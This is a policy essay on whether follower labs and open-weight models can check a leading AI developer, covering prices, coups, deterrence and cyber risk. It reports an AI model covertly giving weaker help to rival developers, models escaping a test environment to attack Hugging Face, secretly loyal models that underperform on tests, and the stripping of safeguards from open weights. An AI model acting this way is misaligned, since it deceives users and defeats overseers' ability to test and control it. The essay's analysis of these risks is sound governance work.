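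OpenAI already had to compete with Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2023 and 2024, before R1's release. Competition may therefore have been a cause of the early price cuts, though a Chinese open-weight model was not necessary for them. Better chips and smaller models were lowering costs at the same time, and even a monopolist would usually pass on part of such savings because lower prices attract more customers.

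Comparing open and closed models helps separate the two causes. Competition keeps a host's price close to the cost of computing, so that price roughly shows how far falling costs alone could lower prices. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, objected to the idea that open models are magically cheap, saying "Everything's running on the same hardware" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). If he is right, a tenfold price difference between models with similar scores is probably mostly markup, though that markup also has to pay for training, staff and support. Competition had not removed it by the end of 2025.

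The labs' profit margins suggest the opposite. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, roughly the share of revenue left after the cost of running its models, fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to figures from The Information cited by Xataka. At 33%, OpenAI was charging about one and a half times its running costs. A seller that cared only about immediate profit could probably have charged far more. Demirer and colleagues estimated short-run price elasticities just above one, meaning that a 1% price rise cuts purchases by slightly more than 1%. Immediate profit is highest when the margin equals one divided by the elasticity, so at an elasticity of 1.1 the most profitable margin would be about 91%.

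The calculation is crude, because it applies an estimate from business customers on two platforms to the whole of OpenAI. Still, the difference between 33% and 91% is large enough to suggest that OpenAI was charging less than it could have. It may have feared that customers who accepted a price rise at first would leave within a year. It may also have wanted to grow as quickly as possible, which is how Toulouse School of Economics interprets the labs' pricing. These explanations overlap, because growth is more urgent when customers who sign up with a rival may stay there. The drop in the margin is weaker evidence that OpenAI held prices down, since newer models may have cost more to run.

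Customers have taken much of the gain as better quality rather than lower prices. The price of a given level of performance fell, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly flat, according to Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the abstract of a talk on the same research. Customers were moving to better models. The median test score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to the journal version, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

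In July 2026, the month Moonshot released Kimi K3, Brockman told journalists that customers now cared about price, "which was not the case three months ago", and that this pleased OpenAI because its models gave the best value. His remark suggests that price competition grew stronger in 2026, though he was also promoting OpenAI's models. The strongest models remained expensive. Anthropic had doubled the price of its best generally available model in June, as one would expect if followers could not yet do the work customers wanted Fable for.

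### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

A lab can change more than its prices. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it wrote in the model's system card, a 319-page document of safety tests and disclosures, that Fable would deliberately give weaker help to people developing rival frontier models, without telling them. Anthropic soon rewrote the passage, but Willison (2026) had copied the original. The restriction covered work such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic would weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or making small changes to its weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

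Anthropic's reason was a version of the acceleration argument. In its *System Card* (2026), it said it was concerned about speeding up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. It added that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned". Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the case that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that if the top lab uses its best model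 for AI research and hinders everyone else who tries to do the same, it continues to advance the frontier and increases its own power.

Anthropic backed down on the evening of 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. The company explained, as Willison quotes it, that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. From then on, Fable would pass flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tell the user, or refuse them and give a reason.

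The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, which means leaving a company, from voice, which means complaining to it. Several facts suggest that Anthropic reversed the policy mainly because of complaints. It did so in less than two days, before many customers could have moved. The users it expected the policy to affect accounted for a tiny part of its business. Fable was also unusually far ahead of the alternatives, by 10 to 20 points on tests according to Anthropic's head of product management, so anyone who left would have had to accept a weaker model. Some of the angriest critics were policy experts and former employees, whose influence did not depend on what they spent on Claude.

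The complaints may have been more effective because customers could leave. Every customer, including the 99.9% of organisations the policy wasn't meant to affect, now had a reason to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. About a week earlier, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to keep their trust. Public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic acted out of this worry, embarrassment or a sincere change of mind.

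Customers could not have put pressure on Anthropic by leaving if the policy had remained secret, because they cannot easily tell a sabotaged answer from a poor answer to a hard question. Anthropic's disclosure made the protest possible. By making the limit visible, the company also gave affected users the information they needed to take their work elsewhere.

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic continued to downgrade requests for help with frontier development, citing its terms of service and national security. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends Anthropic's right to refuse such help, even if the motive is partly commercial, and criticises only the secrecy. The users who lost most can do little to force a change by leaving, because they are building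 competing models and Anthropic would rather not serve them.

Researchers can still respond by building a substitute. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the episode had motivated his colleagues who develop open models, and Konwinski called for a well-funded public research effort at the frontier. Such projects could eventually give researchers an alternative, but they would take far longer than two days.

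Anthropic also kept a less publicised term under which it retained every Fable user's data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around its safeguards. The company admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this change "carries real costs for us with customers". Customers who could not accept the term were free to use another model, but Anthropic evidently thought Fable was good enough that most would stay.

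### The access order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, a US export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The order led Anthropic to switch off both models worldwide, though its other models stayed available. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

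The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company tested other models on the same material, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

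The tests supported the objection Anthropic had made on the first day, but access returned only in stages, after more than two weeks of negotiation. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It removed the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also offered the government early access to future models, computing power for testing and faster warnings about misuse. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

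Customers got back a more restricted product. The new filter blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and some users complained that Fable had become worse. Competition from other suppliers had not protected customers from the order or the terms of the settlement.

Many customers still had something to use in the meantime. The simplest substitute was Opus 4.8, which Anthropic still sold and which already handled the requests that Fable's safeguards blocked. Another option was OpenAI, and Gordon reports that Japan suggested turning to it for its cyber defences. But OpenAI is subject to the same government, and it previewed GPT-5.6 for US officials before releasing it in July. A foreign customer who switched to OpenAI would have had no protection against a second order.

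Downloadable Chinese models offered that protection, although they were some months behind. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released during the same episode, came within a percentage point of Opus 4.8 on one important test of agents and cost about a fifth as much, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. Gordon reports that Z.ai used the opportunity to criticise models that a government could withdraw at any moment, and that its shares rose by more than 30% in a day. The rise reflects what investors expected, but is weak evidence of how many customers moved.

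No supplier could replace everything. Customers who used Fable for routine programming could switch with some loss of quality and convenience, but those who needed it for work that only Fable could do had to wait. Mythos 5's security partners had the poorest substitutes because they had been given access specifically for its unusual skill at finding flaws. The foreign partners were still waiting when Fable returned. Customers who depend most on the leader's advantage therefore get the least protection from followers, against both high prices and loss of access.

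A month later, a customer did use a follower's model to get around a refusal. OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with an American model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, Forlini reports. It then turned to GLM-5.2. It needed a model that was capable enough and that nobody else could stop it from using.

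## Whether followers could stop a leader from seizing political or military power

Stopping a lab or a government from taking over a country would require enough force or allies to defeat it, and a good model would provide only part of that. Competition protects customers more easily, because a customer who dislikes a lab's terms only needs another supplier.

In the worst case, the leader would have a decisive advantage, an idea from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Bostrom meant the ability to create a "singleton" and use it to dictate the future. Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single coordinated decision-making agency at the top. It could be a dictatorship or a world government that answers to everyone.

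Under Pimpale's narrower test, an actor has a decisive advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance, and might plausibly be willing to do so. A weapon that a government would never use therefore doesn't give it a decisive advantage.

The United States came closest to this position early in the Cold War, when it alone had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. Eisenhower balked at the likely number of deaths, and the opportunity shrank as the Soviet Union built bombers and then missiles. For several years, the Soviet Union was safe from an American attack mainly because American leaders didn't want to launch one.

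Critics doubt that AI could give anyone a similar lead. Developing a new weapon and fitting it into an army takes energy, physical experiments and time as well as intelligence. The victim might still retaliate with a few nuclear missiles, and the leader's secrets might leak. These objections are weaker when people who already hold powerful positions in a country try to take it over.

### How a small group could take over a country

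Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe such a takeover in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. The plotters needed soldiers to carry them out and officials to run the country afterwards, and those people could refuse. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways.

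Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally. A president who is formally commander-in-chief has a defensible reason to demand that military robots follow presidential orders. If the designers don't specify how the robots should respond to illegal orders, the robots may carry them out.

The loyalty could also be secret. A lab's chief executive could tell the lab's AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would build the same loyalty into its successor. Eventually the army might buy systems that pass its tests but obey the executive. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, although the deception in early examples was easy to detect.

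A few people could keep the best systems for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves. They could use these systems to take control of the army's robots or to build weapons in automated factories. Controlling part of the army could be enough, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out. A head of state might not need force, because AI could help the government win elections, find legal loopholes and monitor its opponents until the legislature had no real power.

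These scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at the relevant work. The first two also assume that armies and governments use such systems widely. They do not assume a single dominant lab. Forethought considers the danger much greater if one lab dominates, but still serious if several labs are equally capable, because an executive or official could misuse any of them.

### Would followers catch up in time?

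For followers to prevent a takeover, five things would have to be true:

1. Their systems are close enough to the leader's in capability.
2. They have enough computing power to use those systems at scale.
3. They are independent of the people taking power.
4. They are willing to oppose them.
5. They find out in time.

A single follower, or a group of followers working together, must meet all five conditions. For example, a lab with plenty of chips can't help stop a seizure of power if the plotters control it.

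Whether followers are close enough to stop a leader depends on how quickly the leader can turn a better system into power. *The polarity problem* compares the time this takes with the time until a second comparable system appears. Suppose a leader with the necessary AI would need twelve months to put itself beyond anyone's control. Followers who get similar AI four months later and take another four months to prepare a defence would be ready with four months to spare. If AI cuts the leader's preparations to six months, the same followers would be two months late.

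At the current pace, a lag of three to eight months seems short enough to give followers some chance of stopping a leader from seizing power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, but most estimates put the leading followers less than a year behind. Pimpale argues that a decisive advantage is less likely if today's kind of AI keeps improving over months and years, because several labs would then make rapid progress at once and none would get very far ahead.

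Others think even a short lag could leave followers unable to stop the leader. They expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and each system builds a better one ever faster. One commenter on the essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …* writes that a one-year lag would then mean "irrelevance". The essay criticises *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of such an explosion, for leaving out open models. One of the forecast's authors replied that the leader would realistically strike first at any rival that seemed a real threat, though probably no rival would seem to be one. Asked for evidence that a one-year lag would make open models irrelevant, the same author said this followed from the forecast's speed of progress.

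The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI research will speed up dramatically, and whether it will for the followers too. Today's measured lags can't settle either question. They also leave out the models labs keep for internal use, which anyone planning a takeover would have good reason to hide.

### Weights without chips

A follower with a copy of the leader's model still needs chips to run it. The number of copies it can run at once is roughly

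N = C / c,

where C is the number of operations its chips can perform each second and c is the number that one copy uses. A follower with the same model and a tenth of the leader's computing power can run about a tenth as many copies. It could run more by slowing each one down, but the total amount of work would be the same.

In an essay, Amodei imagines a "country" of 100 million AI geniuses in a data centre, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. A follower with the same model and a tenth of the chips would have 10 million in total, so it would need all of them to match the leader's effort in weapons research alone.

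A follower with a tenth of the leader's AI workforce may be able to mount some kinds of defence. Forethought calculates that if models become as efficient as the human brain, an AI company could run one to ten billion copies by 2030. A tenth of that is at least 100 million expert workers, who might find most of the flaws in an army's software. But an attacker with ten times as many would probably find some flaws the defenders had missed, and a few might be enough for a successful attack.

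More efficient models would help a follower, but probably not for long. If a design like that of Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cut the computing power needed to run each copy of a model to a third or a quarter, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips could run 30–40% as many copies as the leader. The leader could then adopt the same design, especially if the follower published it, and regain its full advantage.

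In August 2026, Amodei applied this reasoning to the dispute over open models in a post on X. He wrote that open weights help somewhat against the concentration of power but are "nowhere near a sufficient solution", and that they shift power towards whoever has the most chips, "roughly the frontier labs plus maybe hardware providers". According to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), Amodei attributes the concentration to scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers spend more resources on them, and not to regulation.

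This conclusion suits the head of a lab that sells closed models, but people without that interest have reached a similar one. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that even the most open AI systems do little by themselves to spread power, because a few large companies control the computing power, data and tools needed to build and widely use them. They were writing mainly about corporate power, but the point applies more strongly to a military contest, where the number of copies of a model that a side can run may matter more than it does to an ordinary customer.

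The best reason to think that shifting power towards the owners of chips would still be an improvement is Bostrom's point that one lab is less likely to acquire most of the world's computing power than to discover a crucial secret. Computing power is fairly widely distributed, and anyone with money can buy it. If everyone had the same algorithms, influence would therefore follow existing wealth and political power more closely. But he added that if chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing, sharing everything else makes it more likely that a small group will find that idea and take the lead.

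Serious AI research cost far less in 2017, when Bostrom was writing. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and says data centres could eventually cost hundreds of billions. Organisations can still buy chips, but very few can afford them at this scale.

Followers could make up for a shortage of chips by working together. Suppose the leader has 40% of the world's AI chips and five followers have 12% each. Each follower alone can run only 30% as many copies of its model as the leader can, but together they can run 50% more than the leader. This works only if all five have comparable models and agree to oppose the leader before it defeats them one at a time or makes deals with some of them.

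Chinese followers have particular trouble getting chips. In July 2026, the US allowed approved Chinese buyers to import some of Nvidia's H200 chips at a 25% surcharge, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. A US official called the quantity "trivial", and the newer Blackwell chips remained banned. The same article cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A country can apparently come close to the leader's models and still be much less able to run them at scale.

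### Independence, willingness and warning

American labs have many more chips than Moonshot or Z.ai, but they are all subject to one government. The June export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how quickly that government could act. Fortune ran a headline saying that the United States now had a licensing regime for frontier AI and didn't want to admit it. OpenAI and Google could plausibly resist a coup by Anthropic's executives, as Anthropic could resist one by theirs. Rival labs would be much less useful against a president who could demand access to all three companies' systems.

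Washington can't directly control Chinese developers, who are under Beijing's control, but it can put pressure on them from abroad. Axios reports that the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese labs accused of distillation. Chinese developers also have the fewest chips among the followers, and the followers with the most chips are poorly placed to oppose an American government.

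Followers' published models might help the leader's opponents. A journalist, an opposition party or a state government could download a Chinese model and run it in America, and the developer couldn't withdraw it. They wouldn't need to run millions of copies to get legal and political advice. Open weights may be more useful against a leader who gradually dismantles a democracy by legal means than against one with an army of robots, as long as the government doesn't seize the computers running the models.

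Competing manufacturers can also depend on the same leading lab. An army might buy robots from several companies that all use that lab's AI to design them. If the AI were secretly loyal to the lab's chief executive, it could sabotage every company's robots. Forethought therefore recommends that armies use systems from several AI developers as well as several manufacturers.

An independent rival lab may not want to fight a coup. It has good reason to fear one, because its owners could lose the company and its staff could lose their freedom. It also has the expertise to recognise a competitor's wrongdoing and a commercial motive to expose it. But coups often succeed because potential opponents think success is certain and give up. A lab that expects the plotters to win may prefer to bargain with them, especially if they already control its chips or its largest contracts. Published model weights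 can't solve this problem, because people would still have to organise themselves and use the models.

Followers could contribute most by discovering a plot early. Pimpale distinguishes weapons that work as a public threat, such as nuclear missiles, from those that work only while they are secret. If a lab is hiding a swarm of drones, a rival may be able to stop it by telling the government in time to act, without building a bigger swarm.

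That requires the rival to know what is happening inside the lab. In April 2025, when Forethought published its report, labs did not have to publicly disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. A secretly loyal model could also perform badly on purpose when outsiders tested it. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer employees would be able to notice and raise the alarm. New factories and data centres are harder to hide than a change to a model, so rivals are more likely to detect a military build-up than a secret loyalty.

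### Deterrence between states

A state that fears a foreign leader could also damage the leader's data centres before its AI becomes powerful enough to dominate others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this threat. According to Pimpale, the paper accepts that a decisive advantage is possible in theory, but argues that other countries would launch a cyberattack or physical attack to prevent it. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

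The attacker needs hackers, saboteurs or missiles, but it doesn't need an AI system as good as the leader's or nearly as many chips. Pimpale considers today's AI development quite vulnerable to all three kinds of attack. A country far behind in AI could therefore restrain the leader, so this check depends much less on followers being close behind than competition between labs does.

Ordinary nuclear deterrence could also survive for some time. It depends on leaders who are willing to retaliate, weapons that survive the first strike, and an enemy that cares about the damage. To gain a decisive advantage, the leading state would have to remove at least one of these conditions, perhaps by disabling every missile and submarine or by building a nearly perfect missile defence. Even with an excellent AI model, the state would first have to build the equipment and learn to trust it.

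The threat to attack data centres has serious weaknesses. Other governments must judge how close the leader is to a dangerous system, mostly without seeing it. They might wait too long, or start a war over a project that posed no such danger. The leader can also protect its data centres or spread them out. Foreign governments have little power to stop a coup inside the leading country before it threatens them, and by then it may be too late. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, becomes a de facto world government if the intelligence explosion is large enough.

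Amodei wants to prevent the opposite danger, an authoritarian state with permanent military superiority. His June essay proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. If the plan worked, China would be less able to threaten or restrain the democracies. The world would then depend more on the coalition's own laws to prevent its members from misusing their lead. Amodei proposes several such laws and says that members should have to reject AI-powered repression.

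### One project or several

Some people in the United States, including a congressional commission, have called for a Manhattan Project for AI, which could merge the leading labs' work into one government-backed programme. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this plan with letting several projects compete. It tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Forethought describes the note as rough research and the answer as very uncertain.

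A single project would remove the pressure to rush that comes from other Western labs, though it might not slow the race with China. Combining the West's chips could lengthen the American lead and give the project time for safety work, but China might respond by centralising and speeding up its own development.

It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government, so its model would be harder to steal. But the model would also be more valuable, so attackers would try harder and perhaps sooner.

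A single project's effect on power is easier to predict. It would have no competitors able to recognise its abuses and no commercial reason to sell its best models to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer separate centres of power. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, but it could later reverse that decision, whereas a lab with real competitors can't end the competition on its own.

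More projects also mean more people in a position to attempt a coup. If a lone project has a 10% chance of producing plotters, and plotters there succeed half the time, the risk of a successful coup is 5%. With five projects and the same chance of plotters in each, the overall risk is lower only if rivals cut the success rate of each attempt from 50% to less than about 10%. Rivals that could detect and resist a coup might do that, but five labs that obey the same president would not prevent a coup by that president.

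Forethought has since studied one intermediate plan, an international project that would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, a satellite organisation that many countries owned together, and several governments would oversee its single set of models. Its value as a check on power would depend on whether any one government could take physical control of the chips.

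In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed making a world of many powers safer by deliberately speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. Examples include better protection against infectious disease and more secure software. If defence takes few resources, a follower can protect itself without matching the leader's. These technologies would help most against hacking and weapons, and much less against a head of state who already commands the police.

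### Courts, regulators, evaluators and public research

According to TechFeed's summary, the investor Gavin Baker argued in August 2026 that society has two options if AI is dangerous: concentrate it in a few companies and politicians, or spread it as widely as possible. Ma reports that Amodei called this kind of choice false and pointed out that institutions such as courts can also decentralise power.

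Courts can order a company or government to obey the law, but they depend on people to enforce the order. If robots have replaced those people, a ruling has no effect unless the robots respond to it. Amodei's June essay therefore suggests giving judges or a legal review panel an "off switch" for fully autonomous weapons, training the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight, or both. It also proposes a ban on using such weapons inside the country.

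Another proposal in the essay would give anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government a legal right to AI at least as capable as what the government uses in that case. This would protect people from being outmatched in court, even if no rival lab offered them a comparable model. It wouldn't help someone the government arrested without bringing a case.

Regulators have more direct power over labs than rivals do. Amodei wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. The tests don't include political takeover, although hacking and automated research are both ways to achieve one. Blocking a model's release wouldn't necessarily stop the lab from using it internally.

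A regulator strong enough to restrain a lab could also help a government control that lab. Amodei acknowledges this problem and would limit the blocking power to the four named risks and add protection against political favouritism. But those limits depend on courts and legislators being willing to enforce them against the executive.

Outside evaluators are better suited to finding a secret loyalty. Forethought wants independent auditors to examine a model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code and records of how the lab built it. The auditors would need tools and AI nearly as good as the lab's own, because a much more advanced model might deceive them. Evaluators can't stop anyone themselves, so someone with authority must receive their findings and act on them. This is why Forethought wants labs to share information with legislators from all the major parties as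 well as the executive.

A research commons could supply some of the experts. Konwinski proposes one funded by public money, philanthropy and companies, with computing power on the scale of a frontier lab. He concedes that its budget would be smaller than the largest labs'. It would therefore be a poor military counterweight, but it could train people who understand frontier systems and don't work for the companies that sell them.

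The table compares how these checks would work against different abuses.

| Check | Coup by a lab's leaders | Takeover by a head of government | Domination of other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival labs in the same country | Can expose the plot and provide other systems | Weak, because the government has power over them | Little |
| Foreign open-weight models | Can help investigators and defenders | Can help opponents with legal and political work | Limited by the shortage of chips |
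| Rival states | Little | Little, until the takeover threatens them | Can deter or sabotage the leader |
| Courts | Can enforce laws and contracts | Can block illegal orders if people and weapons obey | Little |
| Regulators | Can test models and block releases | Weak if the same leader controls them | Little |
| Outside evaluators | Can look for secret loyalties and hidden capabilities | Can inspect government systems if they have access | Little without an international agreement |
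| Research commons | Can supply independent experts | Can supply experts, but may lose its public funding | Little |

Several of these checks would work better if rival labs survived. An army can buy from two independent AI developers only if both make good enough systems, and an auditor can use one lab's model to examine another's. Forethought recommends that military procurement rules require buying from more than one independent developer. It also recommends arranging command so that no single person controls enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. Competition between labs would give a government the suppliers it needs to follow the procurement rules, but the government would still have to adopt them.

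## What else spreads when followers stay close

A follower that catches up with the leader gives customers another supplier, but it may also give criminals a tool they lacked. The lag between leader and follower is the time everyone else has to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. AISI calls it "preparation time" for defenders who can already use the best closed models. A shorter lag restrains the leader sooner but gives those defenders less time.

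### Four months or twelve

Developers took about two weeks on average to fix serious software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. Companies then have to install the fix. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that the median time to patch a critical flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025. At those speeds, a flaw reported today will still be open at half of companies roughly 57 days from now.

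Suppose attackers get a model like the leader's after four months, or about 120 days. Fixing a flaw and getting the fix installed at half of companies takes 57 days, so defenders have 63 days to find and report flaws if those companies are to be protected in time. Tripling the lag to twelve months gives defenders 308 days, almost five times as long, because fixing and installing still take 57 days.

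The longer lag also gives the leader eight more months without a rival. Customers who need the newest model for their work have no substitute for a year. If the leader needs twelve months to put itself beyond anyone's control, followers that catch up after a year and then take four months to prepare a defence are ready only in month 16.

| | 4-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' wait for a substitute for the leader's newest capability | 4 months | 12 months |
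| Followers' defence against a leader that needs 12 months to entrench itself | Ready 4 months early | Ready 4 months late |
| Time to report flaws so that half of companies install the fix before attackers catch up | 63 days | 308 days |

This trade-off would be milder if followers caught up quickly at office work and slowly at hacking. So far they lag by similar amounts in both, and Z.ai's experience suggests that the skills are hard to separate. Its GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 but had more training, and became much better at complex coding. Its cyber capability also "developed faster than we expected", according to the model card, *GLM-5.3*.

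### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A closed lab that discovers misuse can ban the user, add a filter or withdraw the model. Anthropic, for example, switched off Fable 5 in June and later restored it with a new filter. These measures work because every request passes through servers that the lab or its partners control. Published weights run on other people's machines, where the developer can't see or refuse requests.

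A developer can still train the model to decline harmful requests before publishing it, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers did so with GLM-5.3 and that the altered model still performed most normal tasks. A developer that regrets a release can take down its download page, but other people will already have copies.

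Legislators face the same problem. In July 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that open-weight models cannot have such a switch, and the bill in effect exempts them.

Closed models have weaknesses too. The July open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, warns that intruders can breach them and that they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. A thief who stole a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards as easily as from an open one. But if the weights have not been stolen, the lab can repair a safeguard after it fails.

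UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Their simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one might be harder to attack. The American closed models again ran with some safeguards switched off, so the results can't be used to compare Kimi K3's safeguards with the ones those models apply to ordinary customers.

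TechInformed confirms that Moonshot published the weights. Better safeguards might have stopped casual misuse, but a determined attacker could have removed them. Kimi K3's limited abilities probably did more to contain the danger, and that protection lasts only until someone publishes a more capable model.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 as a downloadable model in August. It had delayed the release by two weeks for extra safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The security research firm Irregular found that the model could complete three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced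 in April. On that test, Mythos Preview's lead over downloadable models had almost disappeared in about four months.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous, and a single test can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. But two other estimates also put the gap well under a year. The US government estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading American systems, and Epoch AI's estimate was six to seven months.

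### When a fix reveals the flaw

Open-source developers often publish a fix before it reaches users as an update. In the meantime, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw and use it against everyone still running the old version, something that used to take expertise few people had.

On 29 October, Epoch AI published a study in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. According to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours and could read a file on the computer of someone who merely visited a web page. The attacks also needed an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch reported it. A similar effort against Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending. The danger therefore varies greatly between products, although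 a stronger model might succeed against Chrome.

Closed models can do the same work. In a June study, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn eight of 18 recent Firefox patches into working attacks, and eight of 21 patches to the core of Windows. Its public models also produced some working attacks when Anthropic switched off their safeguards. Anthropic can keep those safeguards on for its customers, but Z.ai can't do that for people who have downloaded GLM-5.3.

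Human attackers are also quick. A researcher at the security firm Dream told Axios that one attacker produced a working attack just nine hours after a flaw was disclosed. If nobody else had noticed a flaw, a company that takes 43 days to install the fix can be in more danger after the fix appears than before. This complicates the case for giving defenders a head start, because each fix gives attackers more clues about computers that haven't been updated.

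### Adaptation buffers

Some people respond to such results by trying to keep dangerous models out of most people's hands indefinitely. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed deterrence by sabotage, also recommends this, by controlling chips, protecting model weights and using safeguards against misuse. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2025 that this approach would fail.

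In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes the frontier from a fixed level of capability. Building the best model takes more computing power every year, so a government could monitor the few organisations able to do it. But the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. Toner writes that work that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. If a certain level of capability is enough to attack a power grid, a government that wanted to stop that capability from spreading would have to monitor more and more people.

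An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute also points out that nuclear controls avoid this problem because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Toner imagines that weapons needed less uranium every year. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the period between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. A government could help power companies and hospitals improve their security, or plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. It could also prepare for biological weapons by stockpiling protective equipment, funding vaccines that work against many viruses, and requiring makers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Toner says she is no expert in either field and offers these only as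 examples. A year earlier, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made the underlying argument that, as AI developers multiply, societies should work to reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread.

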